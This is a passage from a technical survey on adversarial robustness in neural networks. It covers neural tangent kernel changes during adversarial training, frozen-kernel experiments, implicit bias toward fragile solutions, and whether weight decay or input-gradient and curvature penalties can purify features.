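Robustness does not always require feature learning, since the paired network on two opposite points is robust without it. Wang and colleagues' theorem holds for any data on the unit sphere and for ℓ₂ attacks with a radius of order 1/√d, but it assumes independent starting weights, a width within its limits and weight vectors that move at most C/√m. It shows that a random starting function makes a network fragile if training cannot outweigh or cancel that function.

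Of these results, only Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem supports a need for feature learning. Pairing the weights does not get around the theorem, which already leaves out the network's function at initialization. However, the theorem applies to sparse data, an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 1/dᶜ, and far more dimensions than any image has.

Fixed features are enough for the smooth regression problems that Hou, Peng and Yang study, but they fail on sparse patterns under a dense attack. Photographs could resemble either case, so no theorem in this report shows whether a network has to change its features to classify them robustly.

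## How do a network's features move during adversarial training?

Researchers often measure how far a real network's features move during training by repeatedly recomputing the neural tangent kernel from the network's current weights.

### What the kernel records

Let φₜ(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights after t epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The kernel at that time is Kₜ(x, x′) = φₜ(x)·φₜ(x′). In a small step of gradient descent, the output at x changes in proportion to

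−Σⱼ Kₜ(x, xⱼ) ℓ′ⱼ,

where the sum runs over the training inputs and ℓ′ⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at xⱼ. The kernel therefore determines how much each training image influences the answer at x. Lazy training keeps the kernel near its initial value K₀, so a kernel that rotates shows that φ has changed.

The kernel has a simple form if training changes only the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network and every output weight is 1 or −1:

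Kₜ(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (the number of neurons active at both x and x′).

This kernel changes only when neurons start responding to different inputs, so it may not reflect purification. The dense mixture barely affects a neuron's response to clean inputs, so removing it would switch almost no neurons on or off, and the kernel on those inputs would hardly change. In a deeper network, the kernel also depends directly on the upper layers' weights, so it may reflect more of the change.

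*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) followed the kernel through clean training with a measure of rotation that later studies adopted. On a set of N images, the kernel is an N × N matrix, and the distance between two such matrices is

S(K, K′) = 1 − Tr(KᵀK′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

Tr(KᵀK′) is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is therefore one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as a long vector. An angle of 10 degrees gives a distance of 0.015, and an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5. Doubling every entry of a kernel does not change the distance.

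A second measure describes how unequal the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the kernel matrix are. The share of the top 20 is

(λ₁² + … + λ₂₀²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²).

Squaring the eigenvalues gives the largest ones more weight. If 20 of 250 eigenvalues equal 10 and the rest equal 1, the top 20 make up 47% of the sum but 90% of the sum of squares.

### Robust and fragile eigenfunctions

Tsilivis and Kempe first examined kernels that do not move, namely those of infinitely wide networks. After complete training with squared loss, the prediction of such a network is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector vᵢ of the kernel matrix:

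f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) (k(x)·vᵢ) (vᵢ·y).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training images, and y lists their labels. Each term is an eigenfunction of the kernel, scaled by how well it matches the labels. Tsilivis and Kempe tested each term as a classifier by itself. They measured its accuracy both on new images and under an FGSM attack on that term alone.

In separating cars from planes in CIFAR-10, the terms with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. They were similar across seven architectures, and some were easy to interpret. For example, the fourth seemed to capture an image's dominant colour, and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many other terms predicted the label well but failed under attack, and their gradients looked random to a human. Because lazy training learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first, a lazy network should learn robust patterns early and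 fragile ones later.

One possible remedy is to keep only the robust terms. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the terms by their accuracy under attack and built classifiers from the most robust ones. For cars and planes, this gave some robustness, and keeping a certain number of terms worked best. For the ten MNIST digits, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, no selection gave useful accuracy without compromising robustness.

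A sum of robust terms can be fragile because the terms may have opposite signs. Suppose three terms output 1, 1 and −1.5 for an image with label +1, and an attack can lower each of them by 0.2. No term changes sign, but the sum falls from 0.5 to −0.1. The experiment also tested only one kind of reweighting, which either kept a term at its original strength or removed it. Another weighting of the same eigenfunctions might have worked better.

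Real networks that train lazily share the fragility of a fixed kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide two-layer networks at a small learning rate and attacked them with perturbations calculated from only the kernel and the training data. These perturbations eventually reduced accuracy to 0%, as did attacks that used the networks' own weights. The kernel formula contains no random initial function, so this weakness comes from what the networks fitted to the data, whereas the weakness in Wang and colleagues' theorem comes from the random initialization.

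### The kernel turns early and then settles

Tsilivis and Kempe tracked how the kernel of a network with six convolutional layers changed over 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. One run used clean images, and the other used adversarial examples from a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In both runs, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training, it rotated further and faster, then nearly stopped after a few epochs.

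Adversarial training also soon gave the top 20 eigenvalues a larger share than clean training did, and the share stayed high. At the same time, the part of the kernel that belongs to these eigenvalues rotated more than it did under clean training, so the leading eigenfunctions changed as well as gaining weight. Tsilivis and Kempe infer that the network learns new robust patterns and comes to depend on them more. This inference depends on the assumption that the leading eigenfunctions of a moving kernel are robust, as they tend to be for fixed kernels.

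The kernel also grew far less under adversarial training, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude smaller than after clean training. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust network should less readily treat two images as similar. But the norm depends strongly on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network with seven layers of weights and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by 1.5 multiplies the kernel by 1.5¹², or about 130, without changing any predicted label. Neither run used weight decay, so moderately larger weights after clean training could explain much of the gap.

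### Learning a kernel, then fitting on top of it

A moving kernel does not show whether a network's robustness comes from its features or from the way it combines them. In 2022, Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, separated the two with an experiment in two stages. In the first stage, a ResNet-18 trains in the usual way for t epochs, on either clean images or adversarial examples. The second stage freezes φₜ and spends another 100 epochs training the linear model

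g(x) = φₜ(x)·(θ − θₜ).

Loo and colleagues call this centred training because g leaves out the output of the first-stage network. The new classifier's output starts at zero for every image, so only the kernel carries over from the first stage. They also freeze the running averages in the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, because updating these averages would change φₜ.

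The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The learned kernels come from 100 epochs of first-stage training.

| Frozen kernel | Clean fitting: clean accuracy | Clean fitting: accuracy under PGD | Adversarial fitting: clean accuracy | Adversarial fitting: accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 34.1% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
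| Learned by clean training | 85.1% | 41.4% | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Learned by adversarial training | 79.7% | 55.5% | 81.2% | 57.5% |

Ordinary adversarial training reached 81.6% accuracy on clean images and 51.8% under PGD. A classifier using the adversarially learned kernel was at least as robust to PGD, even though its second stage used only clean images. The same was true at a radius of 8/255, where centred training on clean images reached 49.2% and ordinary adversarial training reached 35.8%.

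The kernel from clean training also supported some robustness, although the result varied widely between runs. This is puzzling because the clean-trained network itself had no robust accuracy. Loo and colleagues explain that a network's final output depends on every kernel it had along the way. Adding up the small steps of gradient descent gives, up to the learning rate,

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − ∫ Σⱼ Kₜ(x, xⱼ) ℓ′ⱼ dt, with t running from 0 to T.

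The slopes ℓ′ⱼ are large early in training, when the kernel is still fragile. By about epoch 30, the network has fitted most of its data, so the later, more robust kernels contribute little. Centred training discards the early contributions and refits the data with the final kernel.

Adversarial fitting on the kernel from clean training gave the highest figure, 76.2%. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for this result. They speculate that it helps to learn the broad structure of the data before the local details, or that adversarial training is more stable when it adjusts only a linear model.

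Loo and colleagues also generated images to match the leading eigenvectors of each kernel. The images looked like noise for the initial kernel, showed vague edges for the clean-trained one, and clearly resembled particular classes for the adversarially trained one. The researchers regard this as support for feature purification. However, each eigenvector combines gradients for all the network's weights over hundreds of images, so the clearer generated images could come from new patterns as easily as from cleaned ones.

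### How far to trust the frozen-kernel accuracies

Loo and colleagues measured robustness only with PGD, and they acknowledge that it has not been proven effective against linearised networks. The high robust accuracies they report are therefore only upper limits, though the 0% for the initial kernel is conclusive.

The linear model's output can jump as the input changes. PGD may miss perturbations that exploit these jumps, because it follows the input gradient, which contains no information about them. In an ordinary ReLU network, a neuron's contribution is zero at the moment it switches on, so the output is continuous. In the linear model with one hidden layer and a frozen φₜ, neuron i contributes sᵢ(x)(vᵢ·x). The switch sᵢ depends on the old weights, but vᵢ has been trained since, so the contribution usually jumps when the neuron switches.

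Another comparison from the same paper adds to the doubt. After 10 epochs of adversarial training, centred training on clean images gave 62.1% accuracy under PGD. Loo and colleagues then repeated the second stage with ordinary gradient descent, still subtracting the first-stage output but letting the features move. At the smaller of two learning rates, the kernel moved a distance of only 0.014 (about 10 degrees), but accuracy under PGD was just 45.0%. They conclude that the features must stay frozen to keep the full robustness. PGD may also work better against an ordinary network than against a linearised one. A gradient-free attack would help decide between these explanations.

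### How lazy is the later phase?

In Loo and colleagues' experiments, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs under both clean and adversarial training. When they switched a network from clean images to adversarial examples after 50 epochs, the kernel moved again, but much less than at the start of training. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that most CIFAR-10 filters keep their direction when adversarial training follows clean training.

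Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ResNet-18 networks for longer, 200 epochs in all, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed quickly at first, stayed almost still from about epoch 10 to epoch 100, and began to change sharply again after the first cut. A kernel that looks settled may therefore be settled only for the current learning rate.

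The second period of change seems to matter more for robustness. Li and colleagues report that different training methods led to nearly the same kernel in the first period and to very different ones after the learning rate fell. They therefore used clean images for the first 100 epochs and adversarial examples for the rest. The network was about as accurate and robust as one trained adversarially throughout, so clean images can provide the early feature learning it needs. Training took 11,500 seconds instead of 18,000. Starting the adversarial phase at epoch 140 also worked and reduced the time to 8,900 seconds, but starting it at epoch 160 slightly reduced performance.

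The longer runs also weaken one of Loo and colleagues' findings. They had reported that adversarial training gives the kernel a higher effective rank, defined as

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_N).

The effective rank is high when many eigenvalues are of similar size. Li and colleagues saw the same difference during the first 100 epochs, but the difference between clean training and standard adversarial training disappeared once the learning rate fell. A kernel can have both a higher effective rank and the larger top-20 share that Tsilivis and Kempe measured, because a long tail of small eigenvalues raises the effective rank but adds little to a sum of squares.

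Training is not fully lazy even when the kernel barely changes. Tsilivis and Kempe froze the features φ after 0, 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training, then continued to train the resulting linear model adversarially. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with training the full network. The earlier they froze φ, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy was.

Clean training shows a similar effect. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, found that the kernel keeps moving late in training but stays within a narrow region. They switched networks to linear training at different points in a run of 10,000 steps. Later switches generally gave higher test accuracy, even after step 2,000, when the rapid phase was over. In one experiment, the kernel changed throughout training without separate phases. They did not study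 adversarial training, but their results suggest that a slowly changing kernel should not be treated as fixed.

The learning rate also affects which direction the kernel moves. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) examines gradient descent at the edge of stability, where the steps are almost too large for training to remain stable. It finds that the kernel aligns more closely with the labels under these conditions, and gives a theoretical explanation for two-layer linear networks. Kernel distance alone would not reveal this alignment. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues more generally that non-lazy networks can learn features in very different ways.

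### Why this does not contradict the theorems

A network apparently has to change its features to become robust, yet for long stretches of adversarial training it behaves almost like a lazy network. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because they concern φ₀, the features of a network with random weights. In the later phase, the network is approximately linear in φₜ, the features that earlier training has adapted to the data. No theorem discussed so far shows that a linear model over learned features must be fragile.

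Loo and colleagues' results for the initial kernel are what one would expect from the theorems. Even when fitted adversarially, the kernel reached only 6.3% accuracy under PGD, and its clean accuracy was close to guessing. Centred training leaves out the random starting function, much as paired weights cancel it, so that function cannot have caused the failure. The result is therefore closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem about frozen features than to Wang and colleagues' theorem. It supports Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem only loosely, because the initial kernel classified photographs poorly even without an attack.

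The initial kernel also gives little information about how practical networks fail. Adversarial examples that Loo and colleagues computed from it did not transfer at all to fully trained ResNets. By contrast, attacks from a fixed kernel worked very well on Tsilivis and Kempe's wide, lazily trained networks.

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, study adversarial training that is lazy from the beginning. They prove that a very wide, fully connected network of any depth then follows the linear model around its random initial weights. With squared loss, the effect of adversarial training on this model gradually fades, and the network ends up the same as if it had been trained on clean data. They offer this as an explanation for robust overfitting.

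Their result depends on an unusual attack, which follows the gradient of the loss for a fixed time instead of searching within a fixed radius. If the network already fits a training image exactly, the gradient of the squared loss is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. This may partly explain why the effect fades. The proof also requires the kernel to stay at its initial value, but it changes in the ResNets of Loo and colleagues.

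In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, clean training changes the features early, and the adversarial training that follows is nearly lazy. Adversarial training on a frozen kernel from clean training should therefore work, because the vectors vᵢ can become pure while the switches stay the same. Loo and colleagues' figure of 76.2% fits this prediction, if it holds under stronger attacks.

The two-layer model is less consistent with Loo and colleagues' result for clean fitting on the adversarially learned kernel. In the model, clean fitting would add a dense mixture to every vᵢ, even if adversarial training had produced the switches. The classifier should then be fragile, but they measured 55.5% accuracy under PGD. The attack may have been too weak, or the difference may come from depth. In a deep network, φₜ also depends on the weights of the upper layers, so a frozen kernel could preserve purified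 weights that the two-layer kernel does not reflect. It could equally preserve new robust patterns, and the accuracy figures are consistent with either.

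## Why does keeping the weights small not purify features?

Allen-Zhu and Li's clean-training theorem includes a weight penalty, yet the network it describes still has almost no robust accuracy. If dense mixtures were only a side effect of large weights, weight decay should remove them with a fraction of the compute that adversarial training needs.

### The penalty in the clean-training theorem

In Theorem 5.1, clean training minimises

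the average loss + λ Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖²/2 + ‖wᵢ‖³/3).

The squared term is ordinary weight decay, and the cubed term imitates weight decay combined with batch normalisation. Allen-Zhu and Li set λ slightly above 1/d and note that the result extends to other values. The penalty applies only to the hidden weights.

By the earlier estimate, the loss pushes a neuron along its own pattern with a strength of order 1/d. With λ near 1/d, the penalty pushes back about as hard once the weight vector has a length of about 1. The penalty is therefore large enough to keep the weights small, but the mixture still forms.

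### A penalty shortens a neuron but does not turn it

A short calculation, separate from Allen-Zhu and Li's own proof, suggests why. Let Gᵢ be the push that the loss gives neuron i, which is the average of s(x) y x over the inputs at which the neuron is active. The gradient of the penalty is λ(1 + ‖wᵢ‖)wᵢ. Training comes to rest where the two balance:

Gᵢ = λ(1 + ‖wᵢ‖) wᵢ.

The factor λ(1 + ‖wᵢ‖) is positive, so wᵢ points in the same direction as Gᵢ. For a given Gᵢ, the penalty affects only the length of wᵢ.

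Suppose neuron i has won the pattern Mⱼ. Its component along another pattern Mₗ, relative to its main component, is

(wᵢ·Mₗ) / (wᵢ·Mⱼ) = (Gᵢ·Mₗ) / (Gᵢ·Mⱼ) ≈ k/d.

The factor containing λ has cancelled, so in the worked example with 400 active patterns out of a million, the ratio is 0.0004 whether the penalty is weak or strong. If the penalty halves the neuron's length, it halves both the mixture and the pure part.

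This holds even if training has not converged. Each step multiplies the existing weights by a number just below 1 and adds a push, which is a small multiple of Gᵢ. The weight vector is therefore the sum of past pushes, with older ones shrunk more, plus what remains of the random initial weights. As explained earlier, every push on clean data contains some of the mixture, so the sum does too.

The same reasoning shows that a pure network cannot exactly minimise the penalised objective. Adding a little of Mₗ to a pure neuron lowers the loss in proportion to the amount added, but raises the penalty only in proportion to the square of that amount. Allen-Zhu and Li write that a robust model also globally minimises the clean training objective, but this can be only approximately true when the objective includes the penalty.

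The penalty also has an indirect effect, because Gᵢ depends on the rest of the network. A larger λ lowers the margins, which changes s(x) by different amounts on different inputs and can change the direction of Gᵢ somewhat. A larger λ also changes which inputs activate the neuron. The thresholds do not shrink with the weights, so when the weight vector is shorter, an input must match its direction more strongly to activate the neuron.

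By the same rough estimate, a neuron that is active only when zⱼ has size v or more has a mixture coefficient of about 1/(dv²). This is k/d for the usual size of 1/√k, but only 1/d for the rare size of 1. A strong penalty could therefore make neurons purer by keeping them inactive when their pattern appears at its usual size, but the network would then miss most of what its inputs contain. With an even stronger penalty, no neuron would be active and all the weights would decay to zero.

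A penalty that treats directions differently could do better. One example is λ times the sum of |wᵢ·Mₗ| over all patterns, which pulls every non-zero component toward zero with the same strength λ. At equilibrium, the push along the neuron's own pattern would equal λ, but the push along any other pattern would be only about λk/d, too weak to keep that component from shrinking to zero. This penalty should purify the neuron, but using it requires knowing the dictionary. An ℓ₁ penalty on the weights of individual pixels is equivalent only if each pattern is a single pixel.

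Under ordinary weight decay, once the weights stop changing, the push on a neuron balances the penalty in any layer of a deep network without normalisation layers. The k/d estimate does not carry over, because it comes from the sparse coding model. For a network trained on photographs, the calculation shows that weight decay does not directly turn a neuron away from its push, but it does not identify what the push contains.

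### The smallest network can be fragile

Training can favour small weights even without a penalty on their size. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying θ, the list of all weights and thresholds, by a positive number α multiplies the output by α². Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the logistic loss by making θ larger, so only the direction of θ converges.

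Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, characterised this direction for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It converges to a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but need not be the network with the smallest norm, even among its neighbours.

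These conditions closely resemble the balance equation above. At a KKT point, each neuron's weight vector is a sum of the training inputs that activate that neuron, each multiplied by its label, the neuron's output weight and a non-negative number. Under ordinary weight decay, the sum has the same form, and the non-negative number is proportional to s(x)/λ. Results about KKT points therefore indicate what a very weak weight penalty favours.

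In a linear model, small weights help robustness. The distance from x to the decision boundary is y(w·x)/‖w‖₂, so the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 also maximize the distance from the boundary to the closest example. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that adding a hidden layer can reverse this relationship, so that small weights make the network less robust.

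They illustrate this with d training examples, half with each label. Example i is √d times the i-th coordinate direction. The table extends their comparison, using d = 10,000, so each input has length 100. All three networks give every example a margin of exactly 1. The norms include both layers and the thresholds, with the layers rescaled against each other to minimize the total.

| Network | Squared norm of θ | Perturbation length it withstands |
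|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class, along the sum of that class's examples, no thresholds | 2.8 | 1 |
| One neuron per example, no thresholds | 200 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per example, with thresholds that block all other examples | 20,000 | 50 |

Vardi and colleagues compare the last two networks, and the same arithmetic gives the first row. The robust network has by far the largest norm. Most of that norm comes from its thresholds, but even excluding them, its squared norm would be 400.

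In the second network, each neuron matches one example and is perpendicular to all the others, so the features are as pure as they can be. The network is still fragile, because purity protects a network only if something also suppresses weak matches. For any given example, the neurons that don't match it are exactly at the point of switching on, so a small perturbation can activate the 5,000 neurons of the wrong class together.

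The general theorem covers m training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other. It requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between any two examples. At any KKT point, whatever the network's width, a single perturbation flips the prediction on every training example when it is added to one class and subtracted from the other. Its length is of order √(d/m)/c, where c is the smaller class's share of the examples. Yet some network with one neuron per example withstands perturbations of order √d. If the examples are perpendicular, m is of order d and the classes are balanced, a perturbation of constant length is enough to flip the predictions of the network at the KKT point, however large d is.

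The limit on m is restrictive, since random inputs allow only √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs, with d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predictions for all of those. In a separate test with d examples, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them.

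### New inputs from the same clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to data that a network can generalise from. The inputs come from K clusters like those in Li and colleagues' *Feature Averaging*, but the centres μⱼ, of length √d, need only be nearly perpendicular, and the Gaussian noise can have any standard deviation σ up to 1. The training set must contain at least K ln²d examples.

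With high probability, every KKT point then classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but a perturbation of length of order √(d/K)/c flips almost all of those predictions, where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. The perturbation points along the sum of yⱼμⱼ over all clusters, where yⱼ is the cluster's label. Because it depends only on the data, the same perturbation works against every such network.

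A robust network exists here too, with one neuron per cluster, weights 4μⱼ/d and a threshold of 2. It withstands perturbations of length √d/8. Only one of its neurons is active on a typical input, so its output is sensitive to one direction, whereas the output of a network at a KKT point is sensitive to all K directions, as in a linear classifier.

The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as the training loss falls below 1/n at some point, where n is the number of training examples. Its assumptions about the data are much more restrictive. With perpendicular centres and a noise level of σ = 1, ten clusters require more than 50 million input dimensions. If the noise is much weaker, with σ = 1/√d, the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image are enough for nine clusters.

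### Why neurons learn averages

Frei and colleagues prove that the final network is fragile but do not describe its neurons. Li and colleagues do describe them, proving that each neuron learns the average of the cluster centres in one class.

The averaging begins almost immediately. The starting weights are so small that, after one step of gradient descent, every neuron with a positive output weight is active on every positive training example. Each positive cluster then contributes equally to the updates of these neurons. The margins of the training examples stay nearly equal, so no cluster's contribution shrinks before the others'. The coefficients of all the cluster centres in the class grow at the same rate, roughly as the logarithm of training time.

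Li and colleagues use no weight penalty, but adding one should not separate the clusters. Training already pushes the weights along the clusters' average, and a penalty would only shorten the weight vector. Averaging also requires less weight than separating the clusters. By the table's arithmetic, and without thresholds, giving each of a class's 25 clusters its own neuron requires five times the squared norm of one averaged neuron.

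Finer labels work because, when the network has to predict the cluster, training pushes the neurons for cluster j toward only that cluster's examples and away from all the others. This is why each neuron aligned with a single centre in the earlier result.

Adversarial training also changes the push on the weights. In a synthetic test with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, Li and colleagues found that an attack radius of 40, about half the distance between two cluster centres, worked best. The neurons partly separated the clusters, though less clearly than with ten labels. The network was much more robust than after clean training with two labels, but slightly less robust than the network trained with ten.

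In synthetic tests, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples did not prevent averaging. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging needs a small learning rate and small starting weights. Their theorem requires the dimension d to be of order K¹⁰, or ten billion for ten clusters, but averaging also occurred with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, so the effect is more general than the proof.

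### A different activation reverses the preference

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, obtain robustness on similar clusters without adversarial examples or finer labels. They replace each neuron's output with

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals ‖w‖ cosᵖ(angle between w and x) when the angle is below 90 degrees. A larger p therefore shrinks the output more when w and x are poorly aligned.

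The activation also changes which network has small weights. Take a class with 25 perpendicular centres of length 1, and require an output of 1 at each of them. An averaged neuron has a cosine of only 1/√25 = 0.2 with each centre. The smallest squared norms, counting both layers, are:

| Power p | One averaged neuron | One neuron per centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 250 | 50 |

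Min and Vidal do not give this calculation, but it agrees with their account of training. A preference for small weights leads to averaged features when the activation is a ReLU and to separate features when p = 3. Small weights therefore do not by themselves make a network fragile, and a weight penalty might even help if the activation is suitable.

Min and Vidal prove that the two kinds of network differ in robustness when the dimension is high or the clusters are tight. If the centres have length 1, the averaged ReLU network fails against perturbations of size about 1/√K, where K is the total number of clusters. The network with one neuron per centre and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations of size up to nearly √2/2, half the distance between two centres. For 100 clusters, these sizes are 0.1 and 0.71.

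Separate neurons would not be enough without the new activation. Suppose an attacker spreads a perturbation of length 0.5 evenly over 100 centres of the wrong class. Each match rises by 0.05, so ordinary ReLU neurons add a total of 5 to the wrong side. The new activation with p = 2 reduces that total to 0.25.

The radii apply to networks that Min and Vidal construct by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow finds these networks from small starting weights, for p = 1 and for p from 3 up to some limit. Li and colleagues have since proved a version of the p = 1 case with fixed output weights. For p of at least 3, Min and Vidal prove only that, early in training on the exact centres, neurons close to a single centre move closer to it and that neurons do not approach the class average. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks closely matched the conjecture for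 p = 1 and p = 3.

The new activation also helped on real images, but apparently for a different reason. Min and Vidal trained a two-layer network to tell even from odd MNIST digits, so each digit was a natural cluster. As p increased, accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack rose, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with a ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits. The hidden layer's outputs varied along more directions than with a ReLU, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this makes the network more robust.

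## Can a penalty on input gradients purify features?

Weight decay shortens a neuron's weight vector without directly rotating it. An input-gradient penalty acts on the directions in which the network is most sensitive, so it might remove the dense mixture without any adversarial examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems do not rule this out, because their clean training objective includes a weight penalty but no input-gradient penalty. The question is still open, and most of the evidence comes from accuracy comparisons.

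### The first-order estimate of the worst loss

As noted earlier, treating the loss as linear near a training input x turns the worst loss within a small radius ε into the clean loss plus an input-gradient penalty:

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖′.

In a linear model, the estimate is inexact only because the loss is a nonlinear function of the margin. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient of the output can also change between x and x + δ. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) tested the estimate by comparing gradient penalties with training on adversarial examples, a comparison it did not find in earlier work.

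### The penalty responds to the dense mixture

The following calculation uses Allen-Zhu and Li's model but is not theirs, since they do not analyse gradient penalties. In the earlier example with a million patterns, 400 of them active, the output's gradient at a clean input has a length of about 162. The pure features contribute a part of length 20, and the mixtures contribute a part of length 160.

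A typical clean margin is 1 with pure features and 1.16 with the mixtures included. For an ℓ₂ radius of 0.02, the logistic losses are:

| Features | Clean loss | Clean loss plus penalty | Worst loss within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mixtures | 0.27 | 1.04 | 2.19 |
| Pure | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The network with mixtures has the lower clean loss, but the pure network has a much lower penalised loss. The penalty underestimates the damage to the mixed network by more than half, yet it still ranks the two networks correctly.

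Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Penalizing the length of g moves every active neuron's weights along −g/‖g‖. Adversarial training with FGM also pushes the weights in this direction, because its perturbation is −εy g/‖g‖.

If we leave out the factor s(x), a clean input pushes an active neuron along Mw* by about 0.001, and the penalty pushes back by almost 0.02. The penalty also increases the pull towards larger margins, which makes the clean push about 3.5 times as strong, but this is still far too weak to preserve the mixture. Along the neuron's own pattern, the clean push is about 0.002, and the penalty reduces it by only about 0.0001 at first and by about 0.001 once the mixtures are gone. In this example, a gradient penalty should purify the features much as FGM does, but, also as with FGM, mixtures that cancel in g could remain in individual neurons.

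An input-gradient penalty can miss the mixture when the network is highly confident. If all the weights and thresholds were ten times as large, every prediction would stay the same, but the loss would be almost flat around a typical clean input. The penalty there would be about 0.0003, although the worst perturbation of length 0.02 would raise the loss to about 21. The penalty would still detect the mixture at inputs near the decision boundary, but a network that fits its training images confidently has few training images there. A weight penalty could help by keeping the outputs small.

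### Neurons that are off at the training point

A more serious problem comes from neurons that are off at x but switch on nearby. Consider a network with a single number t as its input and one hidden neuron:

f(t) = 1 − 100·ReLU(0.95 − t).

At t = 1, with label +1, the prediction is correct and the slope is zero, so the input-gradient penalty is also zero. The slope stays at zero if the neuron's weights change slightly, so the penalty has no effect on how training updates them. Yet f(0.9) = −4, so a perturbation of 0.1 flips the prediction.

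FGM also fails here, because the gradient at t = 1 is zero. PGD usually starts at a random point within the radius. For a radius of 0.1, a quarter of these starting points have t below 0.95, where the neuron is on and PGD can follow its gradient.

With a smooth activation, the input gradient reflects the neuron's effect from further away. Replacing ReLU(z) with log(1 + exp(50z))/50 gives a slope of about 7.6 at t = 1, which the penalty can reduce. With 1,000 in place of 50, the activation is still smooth, but the slope is practically zero. The activation therefore has to be smooth on the scale of the perturbation.

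Few neurons switch on or off within the attack radius in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, but many can in a deep network. Gradient penalties should therefore approximate adversarial training best when the radius is small, the activation is smooth, or another term limits how quickly the gradient changes.

### Adding control of curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how curvature limits the benefit of a small gradient. They approximate the loss near x by a quadratic function. Let g now be the loss gradient, ν the largest curvature, and c the increase in loss that changes the prediction. If g points in the direction of largest curvature, the shortest successful ℓ₂ perturbation has length

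(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

When c = 1, reducing the gradient's length from 1 to 0.1 increases the required perturbation from 1 to 10 if the loss has almost no curvature, but only from 0.36 to 0.44 if ν = 10.

Their penalty, called CURE, compares gradients at two points:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²,

where z is the direction of an FGSM step and h is a fixed distance. The distance matters because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its output are zero at almost every point. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) deals with the same difficulty in another setting, a penalty against misleading cues, by using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

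Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger WideResNet reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. The WideResNet's accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 attack steps, and was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack, so its robustness probably didn't come only from gradients that mislead the attack.

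Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the error of the first-order estimate directly. Their measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|.

The loss at x + δ can differ from the loss at x by at most |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ. In the one-neuron example with a radius of 0.1, the gradient term is zero, but γ is about 3.7. Limiting γ would therefore address this neuron, which the gradient penalty misses.

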